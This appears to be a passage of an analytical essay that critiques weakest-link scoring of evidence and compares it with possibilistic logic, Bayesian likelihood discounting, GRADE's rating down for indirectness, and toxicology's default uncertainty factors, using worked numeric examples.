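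The main theoretical support for the weakest-link rule comes from possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed over four decades. It gives each statement a degree of certainty rather than a probability. A conclusion is at least as certain as the least certain statement used to derive it. Suppose it is certain to degree 0.7 that the second city can hire trained tutors, and to degree 0.4 that scores will rise if it does. Then the conclusion that scores will rise is certain to at least degree 0.4.

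Possibilistic logic supports taking the minimum along a chain, but not the rest of the scheme. Its zero means that nothing supports a statement, and someone with no information gives zero to both the statement and its opposite, whereas zero in the January paper means disproof. Possibilistic logic also needs only the order of the degrees, but subtracting 0.4 requires meaningful distances between them. Most importantly, when two separate derivations in possibilistic logic reach the same conclusion, the conclusion keeps the higher certainty, so adding a weak argument to a strong one cannot lower it.

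Gilda and Gilda also offer a proof that the minimum is the only suitable t-norm. T-norms are formulas that logicians use to combine scores between 0 and 1 in the way that "and" combines true and false. The minimum is the only t-norm for which combining a score with itself leaves it unchanged. That is useful if a team records one benchmark twice by mistake. But two different premises that both score 0.9 are not duplicates, and the proof gives no reason to treat them as if they were. The April paper accepts that multiplication also keeps a conclusion at or below its weakest premise.

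The weakest-link rule has modest empirical support. In the April paper, Gilda and Gilda say that Jacovi and colleagues confirmed it for AI models that reason step by step. But *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduces a benchmark for programs that check such reasoning, and notes that an answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. A bad step undermines the justification but doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false. For example, Redis might handle the real traffic well even though the team's forecast came from a blog post.

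### Penalising each item or the whole argument

The January paper penalises each piece of evidence and then takes the lowest result. Pattern B.3 of FPF takes the lowest R, then subtracts the largest penalty in the argument. Suppose item A is a public benchmark with R = 0.9 at CL1, and item B is the team's own traffic forecast with R = 0.6 at CL3.

| Method | Item A | Item B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
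| Penalise each item, then take the minimum | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Take the lowest R, then subtract the worst penalty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

With ForgePlan's threshold of 0.5, the choice of method could settle whether the decision goes ahead.

Pattern B.3 in effect penalizes the forecast for the benchmark's mismatch. That makes sense if the mismatch is between the benchmark and the forecast, such as when they count "requests" differently, because the conclusion depends on combining them. It makes little sense if the only problem is that the benchmark ran on somebody else's servers, because that doesn't make the team's own forecast any worse.

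The version of pattern B.3 that FPF published on 10 May 2026 keeps this formula and allows exceptions only for stricter rules. By that standard, the answer of 0.5 in Gilda and Gilda's January paper is too lenient. In longer chains, however, their formula can be stricter. If a finding starts at 0.9 and passes through three claims, each with a CL2 mismatch, their formula subtracts 0.10 at every step, leaving 0.6. Pattern B.3 subtracts only the worst penalty in the chain, once, leaving 0.8. Readers therefore can't reconstruct a published score unless they know which method the team used.

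### Evidence in parallel

Suppose a team tests its service on its own production servers and gives the result an R of 0.9. It then finds a public benchmark that also reports good performance, with R = 0.8 at CL1. The penalty reduces the benchmark's score to 0.4. The two results agree, and the internal test alone would support the decision. Yet under the weakest-link rule, the decision's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the team can restore it by deleting the benchmark from the record.

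Under the weakest-link rule, removing weak evidence can raise a score. In ForgePlan's example, a decision about a database rests on a staging benchmark at 0.9, a code review at 0.55, and a developer's note at 0.10 that the database felt fast on a laptop. ForgePlan recommends either replacing the note with a proper benchmark or deleting it. Deleting it raises the decision's score from 0.10 to 0.55, although nobody has learned anything new about the database. Losing the note does little harm, but the code review found a real problem with simultaneous writes, and deleting the review too would raise the score to 0.9.

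One of Gilda and Gilda's software tests appears to rule out this behaviour. The appendix to the January paper reports that the software passed a test that adding evidence does not lower a score. That conflicts with another property on the appendix's list, that a decision never scores above its lowest piece of evidence. A decision resting on one item at 0.9 can score 0.9, but adding an item at 0.4 limits the score to 0.4. The main text calls the tested property monotonicity and defines it as the principle that *improving* an existing item never lowers the score. The minimum does have that property, which is probably the one the software tested.

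The April paper excludes evidence with no scope match instead of giving it a score of zero. This is sensible because an irrelevant study no longer reduces a decision's score to zero, but it creates a different anomaly. A partly relevant benchmark still lowers the score to 0.4, while an irrelevant one leaves it at 0.9. A rater who changes a benchmark's grade from "different context" to "no match" therefore raises the decision's score.

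FPF's companion text on reliability has a better rule. It takes the lowest score along each line of argument, but the highest score across independent lines that lead to the same conclusion. The internal test at 0.9 and the benchmark at 0.4 then give 0.9, the same score as without the benchmark. Possibilistic logic gives the same answer. Users must record why the lines are independent, for example because they used separate equipment or datasets. Otherwise, they count as a single line and the lowest score applies.

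Pattern B.3 does not apply this distinction in its own example of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies. In the example, two randomised trials and an observational study address the same claim, and the summary's score is the lowest of their scores minus the penalty for CL1. With invented scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for the trials, 0.5 for the observational study and a penalty of 0.4, the result is 0.1. Dropping the observational study would raise it to 0.4, even if that study had found the same benefit as the trials. The pattern does limit the minimum to evidence that the conclusion needs, but a summary of two good trials does not usually need a third, weaker study.

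### Discounting a likelihood ratio

Bayesian updating handles a second supporting result differently. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. From even odds, an internal test with a ratio of 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. Suppose the public benchmark has a ratio of 4 for its own setting, and the team discounts it to 2 because the team's setting is different. The odds become 18 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.947, compared with 0.973 without the discount.

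The natural floor here is "no change". Evidence from an unrelated field has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability at 0.90. The same limit applies to contrary evidence. A benchmark that counts against the claim might have a ratio of 1/4, which would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.69. If the team discounts the ratio to 1/2 because of the mismatch, the probability falls only to 0.82. A poor match therefore weakens contrary evidence as well as supporting evidence. In ForgePlan, by contrast, contrary evidence lowers the score more when it comes from a less similar setting.

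Subtraction moves scores towards zero instead. Suppose an official in the second city thinks tutoring is as likely to work there as not. If the trial's R of 0.8 is the probability it would justify from even odds, its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Discounting that ratio to 2 raises the official's probability from 0.50 to 0.67. Subtracting the CL1 penalty from R gives 0.4. Read as a probability, 0.4 is below the official's initial 0.50, so a favourable trial would have made tutoring look less likely to work. The comparison fails if R measures only the strength of a warrant, as FPF's companion text holds, but then the official still doesn't know how likely tutoring is to work.

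There is more than one way to discount a ratio. An analyst can raise it to a power between 0 and 1, as statisticians do with whole datasets when they use power priors. A power of one half turns 4 into 2. Or the analyst can put a probability on the evidence being relevant at all. Suppose a service that is fast enough for the team passes the public benchmark 80 percent of the time, and one that is too slow passes 20 percent of the time. That is a ratio of 4. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the benchmark has no bearing on the team's servers, in which case a service passes half the time either way. The chances of a pass become

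if the claim is true: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

if the claim is false: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32

and the ratio falls to about 2.1. Even a benchmark that never made a mistake in its own setting would have a ratio of only 0.8/0.2 = 4, because better testing cannot remove the 40 percent chance of irrelevance. Raising a ratio to a power imposes no such ceiling. The relevance calculation is better suited to a large, careful study in a doubtful setting, since the doubt concerns the setting rather than the study. But the 40 percent and the power of one half are both judgements, and an analyst who invents them has no firmer basis than the penalty table does.

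Multiplying ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, given whether the claim is true. This requirement addresses one of Gilda and Gilda's main worries, that an AI assistant could produce ten vague observations which software would then combine into apparent certainty. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would correctly raise even odds to a probability of 0.86. If the ten are restatements of one blog post, they contain only one observation, and the probability should rise only to 0.55. Counting the restatements once solves the problem without a rule that ignores corroboration.

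### The authors' reply and their alternatives

Gilda and Gilda accept the objection about parallel evidence, agreeing that three independent studies with R = 0.8 should give more confidence than one and that their rule treats the two cases alike. They call this a deliberate trade-off because they would rather be too cautious than too confident. For now they use the minimum everywhere, but they propose software that would detect how pieces of evidence depend on one another and choose a suitable formula.

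Caution is a fair reason to leave a score at 0.9 when a second study agrees, but a poor reason to lower it to 0.4. The rule could also make scores too high if teams respond by deleting evidence from their records, since they can delete contrary evidence as easily as weak support.

The January paper's formulas would not solve the problem. For independent evidence, it suggests multiplying the scores, but 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.36, which is even lower than the minimum, 0.4. For redundant evidence, it suggests an ordered weighted average, which sorts the scores and weights each by its rank. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.65, and no weights can give more than 0.9.

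By April, Gilda and Gilda describe a flat minimum across mixed evidence as "epistemically unsound". They now sort evidence by its role, combine the scores within each role, and take the lowest result across roles. Checks that software must pass, such as whether the code compiles, still use the minimum. Reviews of quality use the probabilistic sum, a + b − ab, so reviews at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.94. This is an improvement, because a second favourable review now raises the score. But performance measurements use a cautious ordered weighted average, so adding the public benchmark to the internal test would still lower the combined score below 0.9.

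This arrangement keeps the weakest-link bound across roles but not within them. The paper maintains that it keeps the bound because every formula used within a role is a t-norm, but the probabilistic sum is not a t-norm, and its result of 0.94 is higher than both input scores. The bound cannot hold within a role if evidence is to accumulate there, because two independent items at 0.8 would have to produce a score above 0.8. The sum also brings back the risk of inflation, since ten reviews at 0.1 give 0.65. A team using it would need to record why it considers the reviews independent, as FPF's companion text already requires for parallel lines of argument.

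## Rating evidence down for indirectness in medicine

GRADE, the medical rating system, also lowers a grade when evidence fits a question badly, but reviewers decide case by case whether a mismatch matters. The name stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers take all the studies of a treatment's effect on one outcome and rate the certainty of that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In 2025 some of GRADE's developers published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it.

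In GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies start at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that non-randomised studies start lower because patients who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, unpublished results, and *indirectness*, GRADE's word for a mismatch between the question asked and the studies available. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that find a very large effect.

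The deductions add up, so trials that lose one level for bias and another for indirectness end up rated "low". The lowest rating is "very low", three levels below where trials start but only one below where non-randomised studies start. So if a non-randomised study has already lost a level for bias, a poor match with the target population cannot lower its rating further.

The rating applies to a specific conclusion. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, define certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a range. The threshold may be zero or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In one example, corticosteroids prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest important difference is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it and reviewers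 do not rate the evidence down for imprecision. If the threshold is 10, the interval crosses it and they rate the evidence down one level.

### Comparing the question with the studies

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for indirectness. Reviewers first write down the target population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). They then describe the studies under the same four headings, using what happened rather than what the investigators planned, since a trial meant for all patients may have enrolled only those at low risk. For each substantial difference between the target and the studies, they judge how likely it is that the size of the effect would also differ substantially. If that is likely, they rate the evidence down by one level, or occasionally two.

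The third step discounts evidence only for differences that are likely to change the effect, whereas Gilda and Gilda's table penalises a "different context" whether or not the difference matters.

Reviewers have to judge indirectness without much data. When the studies include both older and younger patients, reviewers can check whether the effect varies with age, and GRADE classes any unexplained variation as inconsistency. Indirectness arises when nearly all the patients were young but the question concerns older patients. Reviewers must then reason from biology or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge is less secure.

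*Core GRADE 5* gives a rough likelihood of rating down for each element.

| Element | Likelihood of rating down | Reason | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Relative effects are usually similar across populations | Adults instead of children |
| Intervention | Intermediate | Depends on the biology and on the size of the difference | Another dose, or patients who stop taking the drug |
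| Comparison | Substantial, if an effective treatment already exists | Different comparators may have different effects | A placebo instead of the best current drug |
| Outcome | High | Improvements in substitute measures often fail to help patients | Bone density instead of fractures |

The likelihoods are verbal judgements, without percentages. Guyatt and colleagues do give figures on how often one type of mismatch, a substandard control group, occurs. In a review of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into a control group after an earlier trial had shown another regimen to be better. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. Among 453 Chinese trials of cancer drugs, 60 had a substandard control group. A new drug tends to look better in such a trial than it would against the best available care.

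Sometimes the direction of a mismatch makes rating down unnecessary. In trials comparing sunitinib with interferon-alfa for kidney cancer, patients whose disease progressed on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib. The trials therefore gave only indirect evidence of the drugs' effects without switching. But switching should have made the two groups' results more alike, and the sunitinib group still did better, so Guyatt and colleagues see no need to rate down the evidence that sunitinib is superior. If the groups had done equally well, reviewers couldn't have told whether the drugs were equally effective or switching had improved the interferon group's results.

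The procedure can also give a guideline panel more evidence to work with. Guyatt and colleagues complain that panels often say there is "no evidence" when they mean no direct evidence, for instance when a drug has been tested in adults but not in children. They advise panels to search for indirect evidence whenever the direct evidence is of low or very low certainty.

Reviewers comparing heart valves for people on kidney dialysis wanted to know how much extra bleeding mechanical valves would cause. Patients with mechanical valves need long-term treatment to prevent blood clots, unlike those with valves made from animal tissue. Studies comparing the two valves in dialysis patients provided only very low-certainty evidence, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials that compared the anti-clotting drug warfarin with a placebo in other kinds of patient. Bleeding was 2.99 times as frequent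 on warfarin, with a 95 percent interval from 1.46 to 6.13. The reviewers rated this evidence down one level because the trials studied a different population, which left it at moderate certainty, two levels above the direct evidence. They did not adjust the ratio of 2.99.

Guyatt and colleagues consider evidence on harms easier to apply to a different disease than evidence on benefits. A drug that helps in one disease may do nothing in another, but its side effects are likely to be similar in both. They suggest rating evidence on harms down by one level or not at all when it comes from patients with a different disease.

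Antibody treatments for Covid-19 show how a change in population can overturn a conclusion. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that sotrovimab, and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The antibodies work by binding to the virus's spike protein. The omicron variant that later spread had an altered spike, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. No one had run trials against the new variant, but the WHO panel judged the old trials to be very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations against the drugs.

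This mismatch belongs in the row of the table where rating down is least likely. The panel changed its mind because of a specific mechanism that a general rule about populations would have missed. Lowering the certainty of the old result would also not have been enough, because the panel had good reason to believe that the new effect was close to zero.

### Surrogate outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Researchers use surrogates because they change sooner and are easier to measure than the outcomes themselves. A review of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve found six trials with 458 patients, but none had recorded long-term symptoms, so the reviewers had to infer symptoms from the area of the valve at 30 months. They rated the evidence down for this indirectness, as well as for imprecision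 and inconsistency, and judged its certainty to be very low.

Surrogate outcomes are the main case in which Guyatt and colleagues would rate evidence down two levels. Severe kidney disease disturbs the body's handling of calcium and phosphate, which may lead to fractures and heart attacks. Early trials of new treatments measured only calcium and phosphate. Several steps separate an improvement in these levels from a reduction in fractures, so the trials' evidence about fractures would fall two levels, from high to low. Bone density is more closely linked to fractures, and they suggest that it may warrant rating down only one level.

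Fluoride is a well-known reason not to trust bone density even that far. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, lists treatments that improved a surrogate and then failed in large trials of the real outcome. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but caused a major increase in fractures. Drugs that corrected abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths, as did milrinone, which had improved exercise tolerance in people with heart failure. In each case, observational studies had found that the surrogate correlated with the outcome. After a one-level deduction, good trials showing that fluoride increased bone density would still have given moderate certainty that it prevented fractures.

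Rothwell chose these cases because the surrogates had misled doctors, so the cases can't show how often surrogates mislead. But they show that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still do harm, which no multiplier between 0 and 1 would have predicted.

Evidence can also be indirect because the outcome was measured at a different time from the one that matters to reviewers. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, which reproduces part of an earlier GRADE guideline, describes a three-week course of relaxation training for people with learning disabilities. The course reduced disruptive behaviour at three months, but the reviewers wanted to know about nine months or later. Other behavioural programmes had shown early benefits that faded by six months. According to the guideline, a reviewer could defend rating the evidence down by either one level or two.

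### One trial, two questions

Whether a trial's evidence is direct depends on who is using it. In a trial of bowel cancer screening, researchers invited some of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to have a colonoscopy. In Poland, 33 percent of those invited took part, compared with just over 60 percent in Norway. Over ten years, an invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18 percent, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people.

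A health ministry can only invite people to have a colonoscopy, and some will ignore the invitation. The trial measured the effect of inviting people, so its main result is direct evidence for a ministry that expects similar attendance. The result is indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, because it understates the effect of having one when many of the people invited did not.

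A second analysis addressed the patient's question more directly by estimating what would have happened in Norway if everyone invited had attended. It found a 45 percent reduction, or about 6 fewer cases per 1,000. But people who accept an invitation may differ in health and habits from people who don't, so this estimate loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

Conversely, a trial can be direct evidence for a patient but indirect for a ministry. Some trials of demanding exercise programmes recruit unusually committed people and give them extensive support. A patient who is sure to complete the programme can use the result as it stands, but a ministry that can't provide the same support should expect a smaller benefit.

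### The dispute over trial populations

Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers that they usually should not rate evidence down because trial patients were younger, healthier or of a different ethnic background. They reason that such features rarely change a treatment's *relative* effect, the proportion by which it raises or lowers a risk. They cite five studies in support, one of which pooled individual patient records from 120 trials to test whether having other illnesses changes how well treatments work. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* advises reviewers to consider a difference in relative effect only if a compelling biological reason supports it and predicts its direction.

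The *absolute* effect, the number of people who benefit, varies much more because it depends on how great the risk was to begin with:

absolute reduction in risk = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

Suppose a drug has a relative risk of 0.8 for heart attacks, meaning that it prevents a fifth of them. In trial patients with a baseline risk of 5 percent, it lowers the risk by one percentage point. If ordinary patients are older and have a baseline risk of 15 percent, it lowers theirs by three. A doctor who discounted the trial's result because its patients were unusually healthy would lower the estimated benefit when it should be raised. *Core GRADE 6* instead tells reviewers to take the baseline risk from studies that represent the target population and apply the relative risk to it. If the relative risk is the same in both groups, this calculation accounts for the difference in baseline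 risk and no discount is necessary.

Rothwell, a neurologist at Oxford, argues that trials are often a poor guide to practice. A review of 41 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health found that they excluded an average of 73 percent of patients. More than 60 percent of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients excluded people over 75. Some selection is harder to see, as in a trial of the Alzheimer's drug tacrine that first gave 632 patients various doses, then randomised only the 215 who had measurably improved.

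The exclusion rates show that trial patients are unusual, but not that treatments work differently in other patients. The tacrine trial is a stronger case because the investigators selected patients by their response to the drug. Its result would very probably overstate the average effect in all 632 patients, and adjusting for age or baseline risk would not correct this.

Rothwell also gives evidence that effects themselves vary. The BCG vaccine protects well against tuberculosis in northern countries and less and less well towards the equator. In a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, the benefit depended on how quickly hospitals treated patients after their last symptoms. Among patients with severe narrowing, the five-year results for stroke or death from the operation were as follows.

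| Typical delay at the hospital | Surgery | No surgery | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days or less | 11 of 162 | 31 of 106 | 0.23 |
| More than 50 days | 35 of 173 | 30 of 113 | 0.76 |

The relative risks in the last column are ratios of the raw proportions. By these figures, surgery prevented about three-quarters of these events in the faster hospitals and about a quarter in the slower ones. The typical delay was over two months in Britain and three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands, so separate trials in those countries could have reached very different conclusions about the same operation.

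The benefit also depended on the surgeons' skill. An American trial of the same operation in people without symptoms rejected 40 percent of the surgeons who applied, and found that surgery reduced the five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. The operation caused a stroke or death in 1.5 percent of the trial's patients, but in 4.3 percent of patients in similar published series from ordinary practice. If nothing else differed, the extra 2.8 points of risk would reduce the benefit to about 2 points.

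These examples contradict *Core GRADE 5* less than they first seem to. Its claim that effects seldom vary is about differences between patients, while delay and surgical skill are differences in the intervention. Guyatt and colleagues consider rating down more likely for differences in the intervention, and they name the skill of surgeons and teachers as a possible source of indirectness. But a busy panel may remember the claim about patients and overlook the differences in care that often accompany a change of patients.

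Another of Rothwell's examples is relevant to the dialysis review. In two trials of warfarin for preventing further strokes, brain haemorrhages on the drug were 19 times as frequent in one as in the other, after adjustment for differences between the patients and in the intensity of treatment. The interval around that figure runs from 2.4 to 250, because the trial with fewer haemorrhages had no proven ones and only two possible ones. Rothwell presents this as a case where a seemingly irrelevant difference between patients had a major effect on risk. But everyone in the comparison was taking warfarin, so it can't show whether the drug multiplied the risk by different amounts in the two trials. Patients in one trial may have been more prone to bleeding even without warfarin.

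The dialysis reviewers' ratio of 2.99 could therefore be correct while the number of extra bleeds remained very uncertain. If dialysis patients would have 2 bleeds per 100 patients a year without warfarin, the ratio implies about 4 more with it, and if they would have 10, about 20 more. A panel deciding between heart valves needs to know how many extra bleeds to expect, and "moderate certainty" in the ratio does not provide that number.

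The evidence for stable relative effects also has a gap. Studies that pool data from trial patients can compare older participants with younger ones, or those who have two illnesses with those who have none, but only among people investigators agreed to enrol. They provide little information about patients too frail to enter any trial, the group that worries Rothwell most.

Comparing trials with records of routine care does not reliably fill this gap. Rothwell notes that the two sometimes agree after adjustment for differences between patients, but gives an example in which a non-randomised comparison is badly misleading. In the European artery trial, 62 of the 1,807 patients assigned to surgery did not have it, generally because doctors thought them too frail, though their recorded characteristics were much like those of the other patients. Comparing patients who had the operation with those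 who didn't suggests that surgery cut the odds of stroke or death by more than half. Adjusting for recorded differences makes the apparent benefit even larger. The randomised comparison in the same trial found no overall benefit (odds ratio 1.02).

Rothwell describes this comparison as contrived, because the doctors had good reasons for withholding surgery. But the two analyses gave opposite impressions of the operation even though they used the same trial and hospitals. When routine records disagree with a trial, the cause may be confounding in the records rather than a difference between the settings. The gap between their results is therefore a poor measure of how much to discount for indirectness.

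Discounting evidence too much can also keep patients from getting effective treatment. Trials of warfarin for an irregular heartbeat consistently found a benefit, but reported fewer complications than doctors saw in practice. According to Rothwell, doubts about whether the trials applied contributed to serious under-prescribing, especially to people over 75, who had the highest risk of stroke without treatment.

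The default in *Core GRADE 5* seems reasonable for drugs whose action depends little on who gives them, provided reviewers recalculate the absolute effect. Rothwell's concerns deserve more weight for surgery and other treatments that depend on skill or timing, where closely matched patients provide little reassurance.

### Agreement between raters

Whether two reviewers make the same deduction depends on the kind of indirectness. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, had two researchers independently answer a checklist about fewer than 30 meta-analyses, and software turned the answers into GRADE ratings. Overall agreement on indirectness looked good, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, but the two agreed very little on whether the populations and interventions were applicable. The overall figure was high because they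 agreed well about surrogate outcomes, which the software weighted most heavily.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tested agreement between raters on three large reviews. In two reviews, the raters agreed on every judgement of directness. In the third, they agreed on only 41 percent, and one of the two raters had rated everything as direct. The perfect agreement is less impressive because Hartling and colleagues left out applicability and asked only whether outcomes were surrogates and whether studies had compared the treatments head to head. Agreement on the overall grade was modest, with kappas of 0.44 and 0.18 in the two reviews where they could calculate it.

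Training may help raters agree. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), raters completed two exercises before grading 16 outcomes, and the researchers concluded that the approach was reproducible. But that conclusion is about the overall grade and doesn't show whether raters agree on how well two populations match.

Reviewers also get little practice at rating down for indirectness. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) collected 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from the Cochrane library of medical reviews and found that reviewers rated down for indirectness much less often than for bias or imprecision. This may be because reviewers can choose studies that suit their question. Guideline panels must answer whatever question doctors bring them, so they encounter indirect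 evidence more often.

Raters may also differ because Core GRADE lets them consider the final grade when choosing deductions. Clarity Research, which answers questions about the method, tells users that if a grade doesn't match their considered view of the evidence, they have applied the method wrongly. In one reply, it advises rating down twice for imprecision if there are no other problems, but perhaps only once if a deduction elsewhere would make the final grade too low. This flexibility prevents absurd totals, but it also means that a one-level deduction for indirectness doesn't have a fixed size, because the rater may have chosen it to reach a particular final grade.

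### Whether grades predict later results

If the grades measure certainty, highly graded estimates should change less as new studies appear. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using a US health agency's version of GRADE. Two researchers graded each of 160 bodies of evidence, and the team checked whether the estimates stayed stable as the evidence grew. In an earlier survey, 208 experts had said how often they expected estimates at each grade to remain stable.

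The experts expected at least 86 percent of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but only 71 to 76 percent did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33 percent of the lowest-grade estimates to remain stable, but 54 percent did even under the strictest definition. Moderate-grade estimates remained stable about as often as expected.

The grades were also poor at distinguishing stable estimates from unstable ones. The usual measure is the C-index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a better grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Random grading would score 0.50 on average, and a perfect system would score 1.00. Gartlehner and colleagues obtained scores between 0.56 and 0.58.

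The way Gartlehner and colleagues chose the evidence may explain some of this. They took their final, "true" estimates from evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, so every question in the sample eventually received a convincing answer. Early estimates on such questions may be more stable than estimates from weak evidence usually are. The result at the bottom of the scale therefore probably makes weak evidence look more stable than it usually is, but the shortfall at the top is harder to explain away.

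A more basic limit for the question of transfer is that the study tested whether estimates held up as more studies were added, and did not separate evidence rated down for indirectness from evidence rated down for other reasons. To test the indirectness deduction, researchers would need cases in which a panel rated evidence down because its population or intervention differed from those of interest, and someone later ran a trial in the target setting. If the later results differed from the original estimates no more than they did for evidence the panel had considered direct, the deduction would have no predictive value.

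### Relevance in qualitative research

GRADE-CERQual is a related method for qualitative findings, such as "parents avoid the clinic because they fear being judged", which come from interviews and similar research. Reviewers start from high confidence and consider four components: the methods of the studies, how well the finding fits the data, how much data there is, and *relevance*, which is how far the studies apply to the population, topic and setting in the review question.

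When evidence doesn't fully match the question, reviewers label its relevance partial, indirect or unclear. Relevance is partial if the question concerns all parents but researchers interviewed only mothers. It is indirect if they studied a different but comparable clinic service, and unclear if the reports don't describe the setting well enough to tell. Unlike a number such as CL1, these labels record why the evidence fits badly. Reviewers then rate their concern from very minor to serious and make one overall judgement of confidence, without subtracting a fixed amount for each component.

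### Rating the tutoring trial

Suppose the second city wants to know whether tutoring will raise its pupils' test scores by at least 0.10 standard deviations, the smallest gain it would consider worth the cost. The trial is randomised and, for this example, has no serious flaws, so its rating starts at high. Its interval of 0.20 to 0.40 lies above the threshold, so the rating is not lowered for imprecision. An official then compares the trial with the city's question.

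| Element | Second city | Trial | Likely to change the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Its own pupils, next year | Similar pupils in the first city | Probably not |
| Intervention | Tutors it can hire | Tutors with similar training | Possibly |
| Comparison | Free after-school lessons | No organised extra help | Yes |
| Outcome | Test scores after a year | Test scores after a year | No |

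The comparison is the main problem. Pupils in the second city who don't receive tutoring will still get some help, so tutoring should add less than it did in the first city. The official rates the evidence down by one level, to moderate. If the city cared about how many pupils later find work rather than about test scores, the scores would be a surrogate, and the official might rate the evidence down by two levels, to low.

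The estimate stays at 0.30 in both cases, although the official has good reason to think it is too high. Guyatt and colleagues handle a similar problem by stating the direction of the error. Reviewers of burosumab, a drug for a rare bone disease, wanted a comparison with standard treatment but could find only a trial against a placebo. They rated the evidence down and presented the result as the *maximum* difference. The official could likewise report moderate certainty that tutoring will raise scores by at least 0.10, and add that the average gain will probably be below 0.30.

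Medicine's default of worrying little about differences between populations is harder to justify for tutoring. It rests on studies of relative effects, such as the proportion of heart attacks a drug prevents. Tutoring gains are measured in standard deviations, not proportions, so those studies give no reason to expect the gains to stay constant between groups of pupils. Tutoring also depends on the tutor's skill, so it is more like surgery than a pill. The official should probably examine the pupils and tutors more closely than *Core GRADE 5* would suggest for a drug trial.

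The starting levels also affect how the city weighs the trial against its own experience. If the city had compared its own tutored and untutored pupils without randomising them, that study would start at low, one level below the trial's final rating. The two ratings would match only if the official took two levels off the trial for indirectness, or if the local study found an effect large enough to raise its rating.

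## Fixed factors for transferred data in toxicology and life-cycle assessment

Since 1954, toxicologists have discounted evidence from animals by dividing a dose that did them no visible harm by 100 and treating the result as safe for people. Analysts who calculate the environmental footprint of products score borrowed data from 1 to 5 and convert the scores into wider margins of error. Experts originally chose the numbers in both systems by judgement, as Gilda and Gilda appear to have chosen their penalties of 10, 40 and 90 percent, but researchers later compared the toxicology and footprint numbers with data.

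### From an animal dose to a human limit

Toxicologists usually start with the highest dose at which treated animals showed no harmful effect. Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams of an additive per kilogram of body weight each day. Dividing by 10 for the difference between rats and people gives 5 milligrams, and dividing by another 10 for differences among people gives 0.5. A 70-kilogram adult could then consume 35 milligrams a day for life.

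Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100, which Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) describe as arbitrary in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. In 1957 an international committee on food additives gave many reasons for it, including differences between species, illness among consumers, errors in estimating what people eat and the possibility that additives strengthen each other's effects. Toxicologists later explained the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences between people, and in 1981 an international meeting on pesticides decided against any separate allowance for mixtures. The factor stayed at 100 while the reasons for it changed, so the later explanation gives little independent support for the number.

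### Replacing part of a factor with data

In the early 1990s the toxicologist Renwick proposed splitting each factor of 10 into two parts, one for *toxicokinetics* (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance) and one for *toxicodynamics* (how the body responds to the amount that reaches its tissues). The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme, IPCS, adopted a modified version in 1994.

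| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

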